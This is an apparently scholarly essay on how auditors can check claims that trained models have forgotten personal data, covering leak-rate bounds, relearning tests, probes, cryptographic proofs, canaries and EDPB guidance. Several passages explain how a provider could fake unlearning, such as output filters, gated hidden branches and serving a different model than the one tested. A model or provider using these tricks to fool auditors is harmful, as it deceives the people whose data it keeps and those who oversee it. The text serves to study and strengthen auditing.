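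If the provider ran the audit, the answers would stay in-house, but we would have to trust the provider, whose honesty the audit is supposed to check. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider measure how much less likely each text becomes after unlearning and show that this drop is larger for the forget set than for the retain set. If the drop is too small to show this, they train the model further until the forget set's average drop approaches six nats per token, a factor of about 400 in probability. A provider can produce this evidence without removing the knowledge. Their deployed system suppresses the knowledge by drafting answers with the original model and rejecting drafts that resemble the forgotten answers. They also measure privacy only for the forget set, so their results don't show whether people like Tom are protected.

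Differential privacy during training limits what anyone can learn about one record. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, querying the original model can't give a β above 0.05. For the same reason, an auditor could barely tell an unchanged model from one retrained without the one deleted record, and a + b would be at least 0.95. Such a model learned very little from the record, so the auditor's difficulty matters less than it seems to. The loss of accuracy can be a much bigger problem. When Xue and colleagues added differential privacy, their attack fell to about chance, but the models' accuracy on unseen images dropped by 33–43 percentage points.

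Unlearning can also undo the protection that differentially private training gives retained data. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, applied three approximate unlearning methods to image classifiers trained with differential privacy. With ε = 2, all three pushed some retained images past the promised risk limit, and deleting the most exposed images pushed more of the others past it. Their attacker knew the training data and could see the weights of both the original and unlearned models. They compared about 250 models trained with each image to 250 trained without it and took the highest risk ratio they found, so chance alone could put some images over the limit. Still, private training doesn't guarantee the privacy of retained records if the unlearning step uses them without protecting them.

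An auditor can test the procedure instead of the deployed model, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues did. This lets the auditor use public or invented records instead of Tom's, but it doesn't show whether the clinic applied the whole procedure to the model its patients use. A zero-knowledge proof of retraining, such as the one in *zkUnlearner*, covers the deployed model without disclosing the data or the weights. Tang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this method because the auditor checks a proof instead of collecting answers.

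## What can a finite audit state with confidence?

No finite set of answers can certify that a model has forgotten, but an audit can put an upper bound on how often the model leaks. Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 independent queries about Edith from a stated distribution, sends them to the company's model and finds her address in none of the replies. The *leak rate* p is the probability that one query from this distribution gets a reply containing the address. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%.

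To derive this, we run the earlier detection formula backwards. All 3,000 replies are clean with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, so we look for the leak rate at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.000998 .$$

If an audit of n queries drawn independently at random finds no leaks, we can say with 95% confidence that the model's leak rate on queries from that distribution is below roughly 3/n. A model with a higher leak rate would produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time.

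The 95% means that auditors who use this method will set the bound too low in at most 5% of audits, whatever the true leak rates are. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's leak rate is below 0.1%. That chance also depends on how likely a leak was before the audit.

Even at a rate of 0.1%, the model could give out the address about 10,000 times if users send 10 million queries from the same distribution.

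### When some replies leak

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934, also covers audits that find leaks. For x leaks in n queries, its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom nk p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With α = 5%, the lower limit is the leak rate at which the chance of seeing x or more leaks is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing x or fewer is 2.5%. Five leaks in 3,000 queries give an interval from 0.05% to 0.39%. If the retrained reference is known to leak less than 0.05% of the time, those five leaks are good evidence against the claim of deletion.

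If the audit finds no leaks, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.12%. The earlier figure of 0.10% is smaller because that calculation assigns the whole 5% chance of error to the upper limit. Either choice is legitimate if the auditor makes it in advance and reports it.

### Why one answer per question can mislead

Evaluations of unlearning have mostly used *greedy decoding*, which picks the most likely token at every step, giving one fixed answer per question. Suppose Edith's model refuses 94% of the time and gives her address the other 6%. Greedy decoding would show only the refusal, but if a service samples the model's replies, a user would get the address about once in 17 tries.

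Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many replies to each question and bounding the leakage. If each reply either leaks or doesn't, their bound is the upper Clopper–Pearson limit with all of α on that side. If each reply gets a score between 0 and 1, such as its word overlap with the forgotten answer, then with confidence 1 − α

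$$\Pr[\text{score}>x]\;\le\;(\text{observed share above }x)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

This bound holds for every threshold x at once, so it is looser than a bound for a single threshold. With 1,024 replies and α = 5%, the added margin is 3.8 percentage points. An auditor who fixed one threshold in advance and saw no reply above it could instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which puts the probability of such a reply at no more than 0.3%. Scholten and colleagues give similar bounds for the average score and its standard deviation.

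They tried the yes-or-no bound on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had edited to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the edit had worked, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper bound on leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The evidence of leakage comes from the correct answers, because a high upper bound alone would prove little. Even 28 clean replies give an upper bound above 10%.

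*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how leakage grows as someone repeats a question. The study drew 200 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies implies the forgotten answer. The table shows some of the results on TOFU, averaged over questions. NPO is a common unlearning method that trains a model away from the forgotten answers, and BLUR-NPO is a variant.

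| Model | One reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 89% |
| Retrained reference | 17% | 62% |
| NPO | 21% | 75% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 25% | 76% |
| BLUR-NPO | 11% | 55% |
| RULE-GradDiff, their own method | 0.1% | 4% |

The remedy that Scholten and colleagues suggested included an entropy penalty, which makes replies to forgotten questions less varied. The penalty didn't help in this test.

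Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but by the same measure the retrained reference "leaks" on 62% of questions. NPO's 75% is too high to match the reference, and the 4% of the last method is far too low. That method may be the best choice for a company that wants to avoid disclosure, but it doesn't imitate retraining. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of forgetting without the reference's rate.

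These figures are also estimates, not bounds. If none of the 200 replies leaks, the estimated chance of a leak in 128 replies is zero. But the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the leak rate is then 1.5%, and at that rate 128 replies would include at least one leak 85% of the time.

### What can an auditor say about very rare leaks?

Safety researchers have the same problem with harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

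To avoid drawing so many samples, they used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by how much less likely it was under the original model. A reply that the alteration made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a reply. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and does not guarantee how accurate its estimates are.

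Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, wanted guarantees. They point out that Clopper–Pearson gives a lower limit of zero whenever sampling finds nothing, which is the usual outcome for rare events. Their alternative explores the tree of possible replies to one prompt:

1. Start from an empty reply and extend it token by token, keeping track of each partial reply's probability.
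2. Explore first the branches that look most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activations.
3. When a partial reply is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it, since every continuation is harmful too.

Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so it is a lower bound on the true probability, and it holds with certainty rather than at a chosen confidence level. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of 6 in 10 million. The upper limit from sampling is still about 80,000 times this lower bound, mainly because 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 sampled replies.

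A tiny lower bound of this kind would refute the claim that the model can never produce Edith's address. To refute the claim that the model has forgotten, the bound would have to exceed the probability that the retrained reference model gives her address, because that model also gives almost any address some small probability.

An auditor without access to the weights can also estimate how often a model behaves in rare, extreme ways. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. They used this method to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive text, in some cases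 with only 200 queries.

The search works because a reply can be somewhat too long, which indicates where to look next. If a model gives Edith's address only after a secret code, every wrong code gets an equally clean reply, so the search has no guidance. The prompts also come from a mathematical construction and don't resemble what users type. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures" and say the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

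### What breaks the inference?

The bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 independent queries, and paraphrases usually aren't independent. Suppose the auditor draws 100 questions at random and has a language model reword each one 30 times. If the versions of a question either all produce a leak or all produce none, the audit contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3%. The 3% bound holds however closely the versions are related. For the same reason, Yang and Yeung also counted their 45 cells as nine kinds of model.

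Auditors can also invalidate a bound by choosing which prompts to count after seeing the replies. Suppose one reply contains the address, and the auditor decides that the prompt was unfair because it mentioned the bell-ringers. Dropping that prompt leaves 2,999 replies without the address and a bound of 0.1%, but the auditor has removed the kind of event that the bound is supposed to limit. Auditors have to set the rules for excluding prompts before the first query.

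Testing many models creates a similar problem. If a company has 20 versions of its model, each with a leak rate of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of a clean audit. The chance that at least one comes out clean is 64%, and the company can publish that result. Requiring about 6,000 clean queries from each version would lower that chance to 5%. It takes fewer queries to choose a version first and then audit it again with new ones.

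Users may ask different questions from the auditor. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Similarly, in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), unlearned image classifiers still recognised about 11% of forgotten images in one experiment and more than 8% in another when the test added noise too faint to see.

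The auditor can sometimes account for the difference between the questions users ask and the questions in the audit. If no question is more than ten times as common among users as in the auditor's distribution, the users' leak rate is at most ten times the audit's bound of 0.1%, or 1%. If users ask questions that the auditor's distribution never produces, the audit gives no such limit.

Finally, the company may deploy something other than what the auditor tested. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage depended heavily on *top-p*, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with repeated sampling at a top-p of 0.2 but grew quickly at 1.0, even at a low temperature, which makes the choices less random. An audit at 0.2 is therefore weak evidence about a service that runs at 1.0. Yang and Yeung cite work in which storing the weights at lower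 precision, a common way to cut costs, often reversed apparent forgetting.

### Which verdicts are open to the auditor?

The most cautious policy is to report only falsification. The auditor publishes any leak that a retrained reference could not plausibly produce, and otherwise reports finding none. The auditor can search in any way, including by following hunches and asking follow-up questions. Sarmasarkar and colleagues take this approach to procedures, with an audit that can reject a claimed ε but never confirm one.

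An auditor who finds no leaks can still bound the leak rate on a named distribution, as above, if they fixed that distribution beforehand and drew the queries from it at random. After finishing the random sample, the auditor can also search for leaks with any other queries.

A third possibility is to limit the claim to methods whose developers didn't know the test, as Yang and Yeung do. They also say that their certificate only ranks a given pool of candidates and doesn't guarantee deletion or privacy for any one model. Dine and Furon also limit their claims, noting that someone with the full dataset, both models and the unlearning procedure could in theory find the forget set by trying every possibility.

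The auditor can also return "uncertified". Yang and Yeung's procedure does so if the forget level can't be identified (as on TOFU), if there are too few control facts for the screen to reject anything, or if no candidate meets the criteria (as in 30 of their 45 cells). A procedure that always had to select a candidate would have reported these cases as successes.

When an auditor abstains, Edith still doesn't know whether the model holds her address. An auditor who always abstains never makes an error, so published error rates mean little without the share of cases left undecided.

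### Two statements about the same audit

Here is how an auditor might overclaim:

> We asked the company's model 3,000 questions about Edith Pallow, and it never revealed her address. We certify with 95% confidence that the model has forgotten the newsletter, as the GDPR requires.

The same audit, with some extra work on a comparison model, supports this:

> From 2 to 6 March we tested version 4.2 of the company's model through its public interface, at temperature 1 and top-p 1, without access to its weights or training records. Before the test, we fixed a program that generates English questions about Edith Pallow and her street. We drew 3,000 independent questions from it and collected one reply to each. No reply contained her address. With 95% confidence, this version gives the address in reply to fewer than 0.1% of such questions. A model with a leak rate of 0.1% or more would pass our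 test at most 5% of the time. We had no retrained reference, so we used the company's previous model, which it trained before the newsletter appeared, as a stand-in. That model never gave the address in 200,000 replies to questions from the same program. With 95% confidence, a model that leaks no more often than the stand-in would fail our test less than 5% of the time. We assume that the company fixed version 4.2 before we drew the questions, and that it answers us as it answers everyone else. We have not established that the model has forgotten the newsletter, and we make no claim about other questions, settings or versions.

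The auditor needs the 200,000 questions to bound the false-rejection rate. The test fails a model for a single leak, so a model that has forgotten will pass at least 95% of the time only if its leak rate is below about 1.7 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 175,000 replies without a leak, nearly 60 times as many as the audit itself. If the stand-in had guessed the address 2% of the time, a retrained model would give it about 60 times in 3,000 replies. The auditor would then have to compare the two models' leak rates instead of failing a model for any leak.

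The false-acceptance rate of 5% applies only to models that leak on at least 0.1% of these questions. A model that reveals the address only after a secret code would almost always pass the audit. The first statement is false of that model, although the second is still true.

### What proof does the law ask for?

The GDPR doesn't set a test for models to pass, although the overclaimed statement also implies that it does. The closest thing to one is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could get it through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". The assessment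 has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". National authorities decide case by case after reviewing the company's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists state-of-the-art attacks. According to a legal summary, *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the company's tests matter.

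A clean audit of answers is relevant to the second likelihood but provides little evidence about the first, so a model that still stores the address but filters it from its answers could pass the audit and not be anonymous. The EDPB's standard also differs from the retrained reference. A model that learned Edith's address from the parish register may fail the standard even if it never saw the newsletter, while one trained on the newsletter could meet it if no trace of her data, or anyone else's, remained. In the EDPB's view, even if a model was trained unlawfully, the GDPR does not apply to running it if the company can show that doing so involves no personal data.

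The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers how organisations handle erasure requests. In 2025, 32 authorities examined this, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. According to the report, a request needs one of six legal grounds, and an organisation can refuse it under any of five exceptions. The report identifies seven recurring problems, none of them specific to trained models. One relevant problem is that some organisations used ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data.

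The report's non-binding recommendations include keeping records of how the organisation handles each request and following established standards for destroying data. McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*, a law firm's summary, adds that organisations should verify that erasure has occurred and be able to demonstrate it. Neither EDPB document prescribes a number of queries, an error rate or a particular test for a trained model. Edith's company could put the second audit statement in its file, but the authority would still have to decide whether a leak rate below 0.1% is insignificant when the leaked data is a person's home address.

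## Which further access lifts which limit?

An audit of answers does not show whether someone could extract Edith's address directly from the model. Her auditor could ask the company for a copy of the model to train further, access to the model's internal states, or a proof of how the company computed the weights. An auditor who prepared before training began could also have planted data to test for later. Each option avoids some of the earlier limits but requires its own assumption.

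### Relearning

For a relearning test, the auditor needs the weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model on request. The auditor trains the model briefly on part of the forgotten material and checks whether it can then produce the rest. In Edith's case, the auditor could train the model on the newsletter's report on the flower show and then ask for her address. The report doesn't mention the address, so a model that never saw the newsletter should not learn it from this training.

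The finite-query argument concerns auditors who only run the model, so it doesn't cover this test, which trains the model further. Two models can give the same answers to every prompt on a list and still respond differently to the same training.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, ran relearning tests on Llama 2 7B models that had learned BBC news articles and then unlearned them. They fine-tuned each model on a small part of the forget set, for 75 steps in their main illustration. The table gives two scores out of 100, one for how closely the models' continuations matched the articles and one for how many keywords from the right answers they produced. SAM is NPO with extra training to resist relearning, and PARS is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

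| Method | Continuations, before | Continuations, after | Keywords, before | Keywords, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

NPO went from almost no verbatim recall to most of the original model's score. But two methods ended well above the original model, so the fine-tuning must have taught the models something as well as reviving what they knew. The published comparison has no retrained model that went through the same fine-tuning, so it can't separate the two effects. (Reisizadeh and colleagues also write that PARS cut the scores after relearning by 61% and 19% relative to SAM. Their table gives 35% and 10%.)

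A retrained control would solve this problem, and it is practical in some cases. *Deletion You Can Check* considers companies that fine-tune an existing language model on their own data. Retraining then means repeating only the fine-tuning, and the paper proposes doing this for a representative set of deletion requests instead of every one. An auditor who knows how fast the controls relearn can judge whether the deployed model relearns unusually fast.

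Another way to avoid teaching the answer is to fine-tune on harmless, unrelated text. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* used this attack on several unlearned models. If the address comes back after training on recipes, the recipes can't have supplied it. But the model may have learned it from the parish register, so this result doesn't prove that the company failed to delete the newsletter.

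Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning, because a provider can prevent relearning without removing anything. Consider again a retrained network m(x) with the original model b(x) attached as a side branch, this time behind two multipliers:

$$y=m(x)+g\,h\,b(x),\qquad g=h=0.$$

If there were only one multiplier, fine-tuning on the newsletter could move it away from zero and reopen the branch. With two, the gradient for g is proportional to h, and the gradient for h is proportional to g. Since g and h are both zero, their gradients are zero too, as is the gradient for every weight in the branch. Ordinary fine-tuning will therefore never reopen it, but anyone who sets both multipliers to one gets the original model's knowledge back. An auditor who read the weights would notice something this crude, but it shows that a model can fail to relearn a fact without having lost it.

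### Reading the internal states

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, called a representation, to the next. An auditor who can read these representations doesn't have to rely on the final answer, which the provider can change just before returning it.

In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such fakes for image classifiers. When a request covers a whole class of images, the provider retrains only the last layer until the model seems confused about that class. When it covers individual images, the provider keeps a list of them. If a query contains one of these images, the provider returns the model's scores for a different image of the same class that the model never trained on. Three output-based tests accepted these fakes 97.0% and 97.7% of the time on average.

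Their own test needs the original model, the submitted model, the forget set, an equally large sample of retained images and some reference images. It has four steps:

1. For each image, measure how the representation changed between the two models in four respects: which units are active, the direction of the whole list of numbers, which reference images are its nearest neighbours, and how closely it resembles its own class.
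2. Subtract the average change on the retained images from the average change on the forget set, so that general drift cancels out.
3. Shuffle the labels "forget" and "retain" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.
4. Accept the deletion if the second largest of the four differences, measured against its own chance variation, exceeds what shuffling produces. One odd measurement can't decide the verdict.

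The test was correct on 98.9% of class requests and 94.9% of image requests, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. It took 4.4 seconds on one network, compared with 91 seconds for an earlier test that needed gradients.

These figures are weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem. Both fakes leave the representations unchanged, so a test that looks for changes in them is bound to do well. A verdict on an unlearned model also counts as right if the test accepts a model on which the provider ran one of six methods, four of them approximate, whether or not the method removed the data. So the test detects a change specific to the forget set, but that doesn't show that the model forgot it. When the provider carried out only three quarters of a request, the test still accepted 84% of the class deletions and 65% of the image deletions.

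It does distinguish some targeted changes from unlearning, since it rejected 97% and 93% of models that the provider had only trained further on the forget set. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking changes throughout a network is much harder than faking an answer. That seems right, but a provider could cheat more easily by submitting an unlearned model for testing and continuing to serve the original. Zhou and colleagues assume that the auditor's software reads the submitted model faithfully, and they leave it to other methods to verify which model is in service.

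### How much information is left?

For language models, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* estimates what remains in bits. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be its representations in the models before and after unlearning. The information that B carries about Y splits into a part that only B has and a part that U shares:

$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{only }B}+I_{\text{shared}} .$$

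The shared part is the residual knowledge. To estimate it, the audit trains two simple classifiers, one on each model's final hidden layer, to recognise the forget set while agreeing with each other as closely as possible. The better the classifiers do this, the more information the two models share. If half of the texts are in the forget set, the models share at most one bit.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the TOFU benchmark, gradient ascent left 0.41 bits, NPO left 0.26, and RMU, a method that scrambles internal representations, left 0.08. A retrained model scored 0.002, which shows that the classifiers were not just picking up differences in style or subject between the two groups of texts. The residual scores also predicted which models were vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a standard membership test.

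The estimate is a lower bound on the shared information. A high score is therefore good evidence of incomplete unlearning, but a score near zero may mean only that the classifiers were too simple. This means a residual approaching zero cannot serve as a certificate, although the paper suggests it could.

Reisizadeh and colleagues examined RMU with a more powerful probe, which can write out answers instead of just sorting texts into two groups. They attached a new output layer to each layer of an unlearned model, trained these output layers on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested them on the other 20%. RMU's developers had found that it did well against simple probes, but these stronger ones recovered a good deal of the forgotten material. The information-decomposition audit and this study used different models and looked at different layers, so their results don't contradict each other,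 but the ranking of methods clearly depends on the probe.

One of the forgotten questions asked when the comedian Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004. The probe on its 28th layer gave the correct year, 2005.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that such a gap can be as wide as one likes. A language model computes a score for every token by multiplying its last hidden representation by a matrix W, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. Suppose that moving the representation in some direction v changes every score by the same amount, apart from deviations of at most s. Then, under the theorem's assumptions, the information that the next token reveals about a secret stored along v is at most

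$$s^2\times(\text{variance of the stored signal}).$$

If s = 0, the output reveals nothing, however much the representation holds. The company can make s zero by adjusting W alone, without changing the layers that hold Edith's address.

The experiments call for the same caution as the relearning test. A probe trained on most of the forget set may learn facts that help it answer the remaining questions, and the published scores don't include a retrained model with its own probes.

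### How many samples does a probe need?

Srivastava calculates how much a probe helps an auditor who wants to estimate the average harm a model does in use. Here, a probe reads the internal states and reports whether an input has triggered hidden behaviour. Let $\alpha_0$ be the probability that it stays silent on an ordinary input and $\alpha_1$ the probability that it fires on a trigger. Its quality is $\gamma=\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1$, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect probe. According to the theorem, the estimate is within r of the truth with probability at least 1 − η if the auditor has

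$$n\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

inputs from real use and as many from the test distribution. For γ = 0.8 and r = η = 0.05, that is about 61,700 of each. The rarity of the triggers, which determined the black-box bounds, does not appear.

The proof mistakenly ignores how many inputs the probe flagged when it corrects average losses for the probe's errors. Suppose $\alpha_0=\alpha_1=0.9$, a fifth of all inputs are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true risk is 0.20, but with unlimited samples the published estimator converges to 0.11, an error of 0.09 when the claimed margin is 0.05.

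The estimate of how *common* triggers are is sound. If the probe flags a share q of real inputs, the share of triggers is

$$\frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\gamma}.$$

In the example, the probe flags 26% of inputs, so the estimated share is (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.20. About 1,150 inputs are enough to get within 0.05 of the true share with 95% confidence. Getting within 0.001 would take about 2.9 million by the same bound, so measuring very rare triggers still takes many inputs, even with a probe.

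Much of the improvement over black-box testing comes from the sample of real inputs. An auditor with such a sample who could score the model's replies would not need a probe, because the average loss over 738 inputs is within 0.05 of the true risk with 95% confidence. A probe is more useful when the model contains knowledge that doesn't appear in its replies.

All of this assumes that the auditor knows $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. Suppose the provider hides the address in a way the probe wasn't designed for, and $\alpha_1$ drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The probe then flags 10% of all inputs, whether or not they are triggers, and the formula gives an estimate of zero triggers. More samples only make the auditor more confident in that estimate. To measure $\alpha_1$, the auditor needs models known to hide knowledge in the same way as the deployed one, and a strategic provider won't supply them.

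### Proving what the company ran

Cryptography can address the origin claim, which no inspection of a finished model can settle. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues have the provider prove each step, starting from an empty dataset. Their protocol uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that are practically impossible to match with different data. It also uses proofs that a computation was correct, which a user can check without seeing the data or the model.

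1. The company and its users agree on a training algorithm and an unlearning algorithm, including the random seed. The company publishes hashes of the initial model and the empty dataset.
2. Each time it trains, it publishes hashes of the new dataset and the new model, with a proof that the agreed algorithm leads from one state to the next.
3. When Edith asks for deletion, it runs the agreed unlearning algorithm and adds her page's hash to a list of deleted records. It proves that it did both correctly, that the list has only grown, and that nothing on the list is in the training set.
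4. Edith receives a short proof that her page is on the list.

If the hash function and proof system are secure, an efficient cheat has at most a negligible chance of putting a deleted record back into the committed training set and still passing the checks. The seed is fixed in advance, so the company can't pick convenient batches afterwards, as the forgers that Thudi and colleagues described would.

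The running times are long even for tiny models. The table gives times on a large server for 100 records with ten numbers each and three passes through the data. The deletions remove ten records from a linear regression model.

| Task | Making the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear regression model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Delete by retraining | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Delete by subtracting the records' logged updates | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
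| Delete by gradient ascent | 53 s | 20 s |
| Train a network with four hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

That network has about 50 weights. For linear regression, the time also grew in proportion to dataset size, from about two and a half minutes for 600 numbers to more than thirteen minutes for 3,324. A language model trained on web text is far beyond this range. Another version of the proof system reduces checking to under a second after some preparation, but generating the proof of training then takes over half an hour.

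Gradient ascent takes the least computation to prove, but it is one of the least reliable methods of forgetting. The proof shows only that the company ran the algorithm, so it would be valid even if the model still gave out Edith's address. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore stress that users must first agree on a meaningful algorithm.

The proof also covers only what the company committed to. The company could keep the old model on another disk, or keep a copy of the newsletter outside the committed dataset and privately train a second model on it. Proving secure erasure is a separate and difficult problem, as is proving which model answers users' questions. The protocol also labels each record with the user who supplied it, so if another villager contributed the same newsletter page, that copy would have a different hash and could stay in the training set.

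Edith's company trained its model before anyone agreed on a protocol. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that users who trust the initial training could ask for a proof of the unlearning alone. Edith would then have to trust the company's account of what the original model was trained on.

Trusted hardware can replace the mathematical proofs. The company runs the training and unlearning inside a protected part of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, and the user receives a signed digest. This avoids the proving times above, though Eisenhofer and colleagues did not measure its overhead. The user has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody can extract secrets through side channels such as timing. Limited memory and the difficulty of using graphics chips are also obstacles for large models. Like the proofs, this method does not cover copies kept outside the protected hardware.

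### Planting the evidence in advance

Answers are hard to interpret largely because the auditor doesn't know what a retrained reference would output. Somebody who prepares before training can avoid this problem by planting a *canary*, a random string that appears nowhere else. Suppose the newsletter's editor had printed a random six-digit number under the page with Edith's address. After the deletion, the auditor ranks all million possible numbers by the probability that the model assigns them in that position. A model that was not trained on the page has no information about the number, so the true one is equally likely to hold any rank and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the top thousand.

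The auditor therefore knows the false-rejection rate exactly, b = 0.1%, without any retraining. The canary can't provide a low false-acceptance rate, because a company that recognised the planted number could suppress it but not the address, and a model might forget a meaningless number while remembering a street.

Tiwary and colleagues also want evidence by design, but they add it after unlearning. Their evidence is the drop in each text's probability, described earlier. For an answer y with k tokens, the score is

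$$G=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big[\ln p_{\text{old}}(y_t)-\ln p_{\text{new}}(y_t)\big],$$

and auditability is the chance that a random forgotten answer scores higher than a random retained one. When they deleted a tenth of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent scored only 0.62. Further training to widen the gap raised this to 1.00. On news articles, their full procedure raised the average over eleven methods from 0.85 to 0.99, but a score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

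A provider can get an excellent G without removing any knowledge, for example by subtracting 10 from the scores of the answers the model was supposed to forget, as Yang and Yeung did. Honest retraining can also produce a poor G, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the training data. If the original model gives Edith's address with 90% probability and the retrained model, whose training data included the parish register, gives it with 60%, then G is only 0.4 (treating the address as one token).

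The user also has to trust the provider's calculation. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that the engineered gap creates a new risk, because anyone who obtained the weights could use the gap to work out which data people had asked the company to delete.

### Inspections and fines

A regulator might settle for making non-compliance unprofitable. Lin and colleagues model this as a game. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by ε, where a smaller ε costs it more accuracy. The regulator chooses a number of inspections n, each at a cost c. A company that fails any inspection pays a fine P and has to unlearn properly after all. Lin and colleagues take the probability of catching it to be

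$$1-e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

For a given ε above c/P, the number of inspections that brings in the most revenue after costs is then

$$n^*=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac{P\varepsilon}{c}.$$

If the fine is 100 times the cost of an inspection, n* is about 23 at ε = 0.1, 4.6 at ε = 1 and 1.2 at ε = 5 (the model allows fractions). Less thorough unlearning is easier to detect, so it takes fewer inspections. In this model, the regulator may therefore do best by inspecting less often as deletion requests increase, because unlearning then reduces accuracy more and the company does it less thoroughly.

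They also find that both sides do better if the regulator announces the number of inspections beforehand, because the company then has a reason to respond to that number. The regulator can still keep the questions secret.

The detection formula overstates the chance of catching careful companies. At ε = 0.1, it gives each inspection a 9.5% chance of success. But the inequalities that Lin and colleagues derive imply that a test that wrongly fails 5% of honest companies can catch at most 5.5% of careful companies, and a test that never fails an honest company can catch essentially none. False alarms also accumulate when a single failure is enough for a fine. With 23 independent inspections and a 5% false-alarm rate, a company that had retrained from scratch would be fined 69% of the time.

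At the other extreme, ε is infinite for a company that ignores every request, so the formula implies that a single inspection always catches it. But the formula assumes the best possible test, which an auditor who only asks questions doesn't have. A company that serves the original model behind a well-made filter might pass every inspection.

Deterrence can still work despite these objections. If ignoring Edith's request saves the company £200,000 and the chance of getting caught is 5%, a fine above £4 million makes complying less expensive on average. The regulator needs a realistic estimate of that chance for the kinds of cheating companies would attempt, but it doesn't have to certify any particular model. If the chance is zero, no fine is large enough. Regulators can raise the chance of detection by using their legal powers to examine systems and records, which involves the kinds of access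 described above.

### What each kind of access leaves to trust

| Access | Limit it lifts | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained controls | The auditor doesn't know how a model without the data would behave | The controls share the deployed model's training history and retain set |
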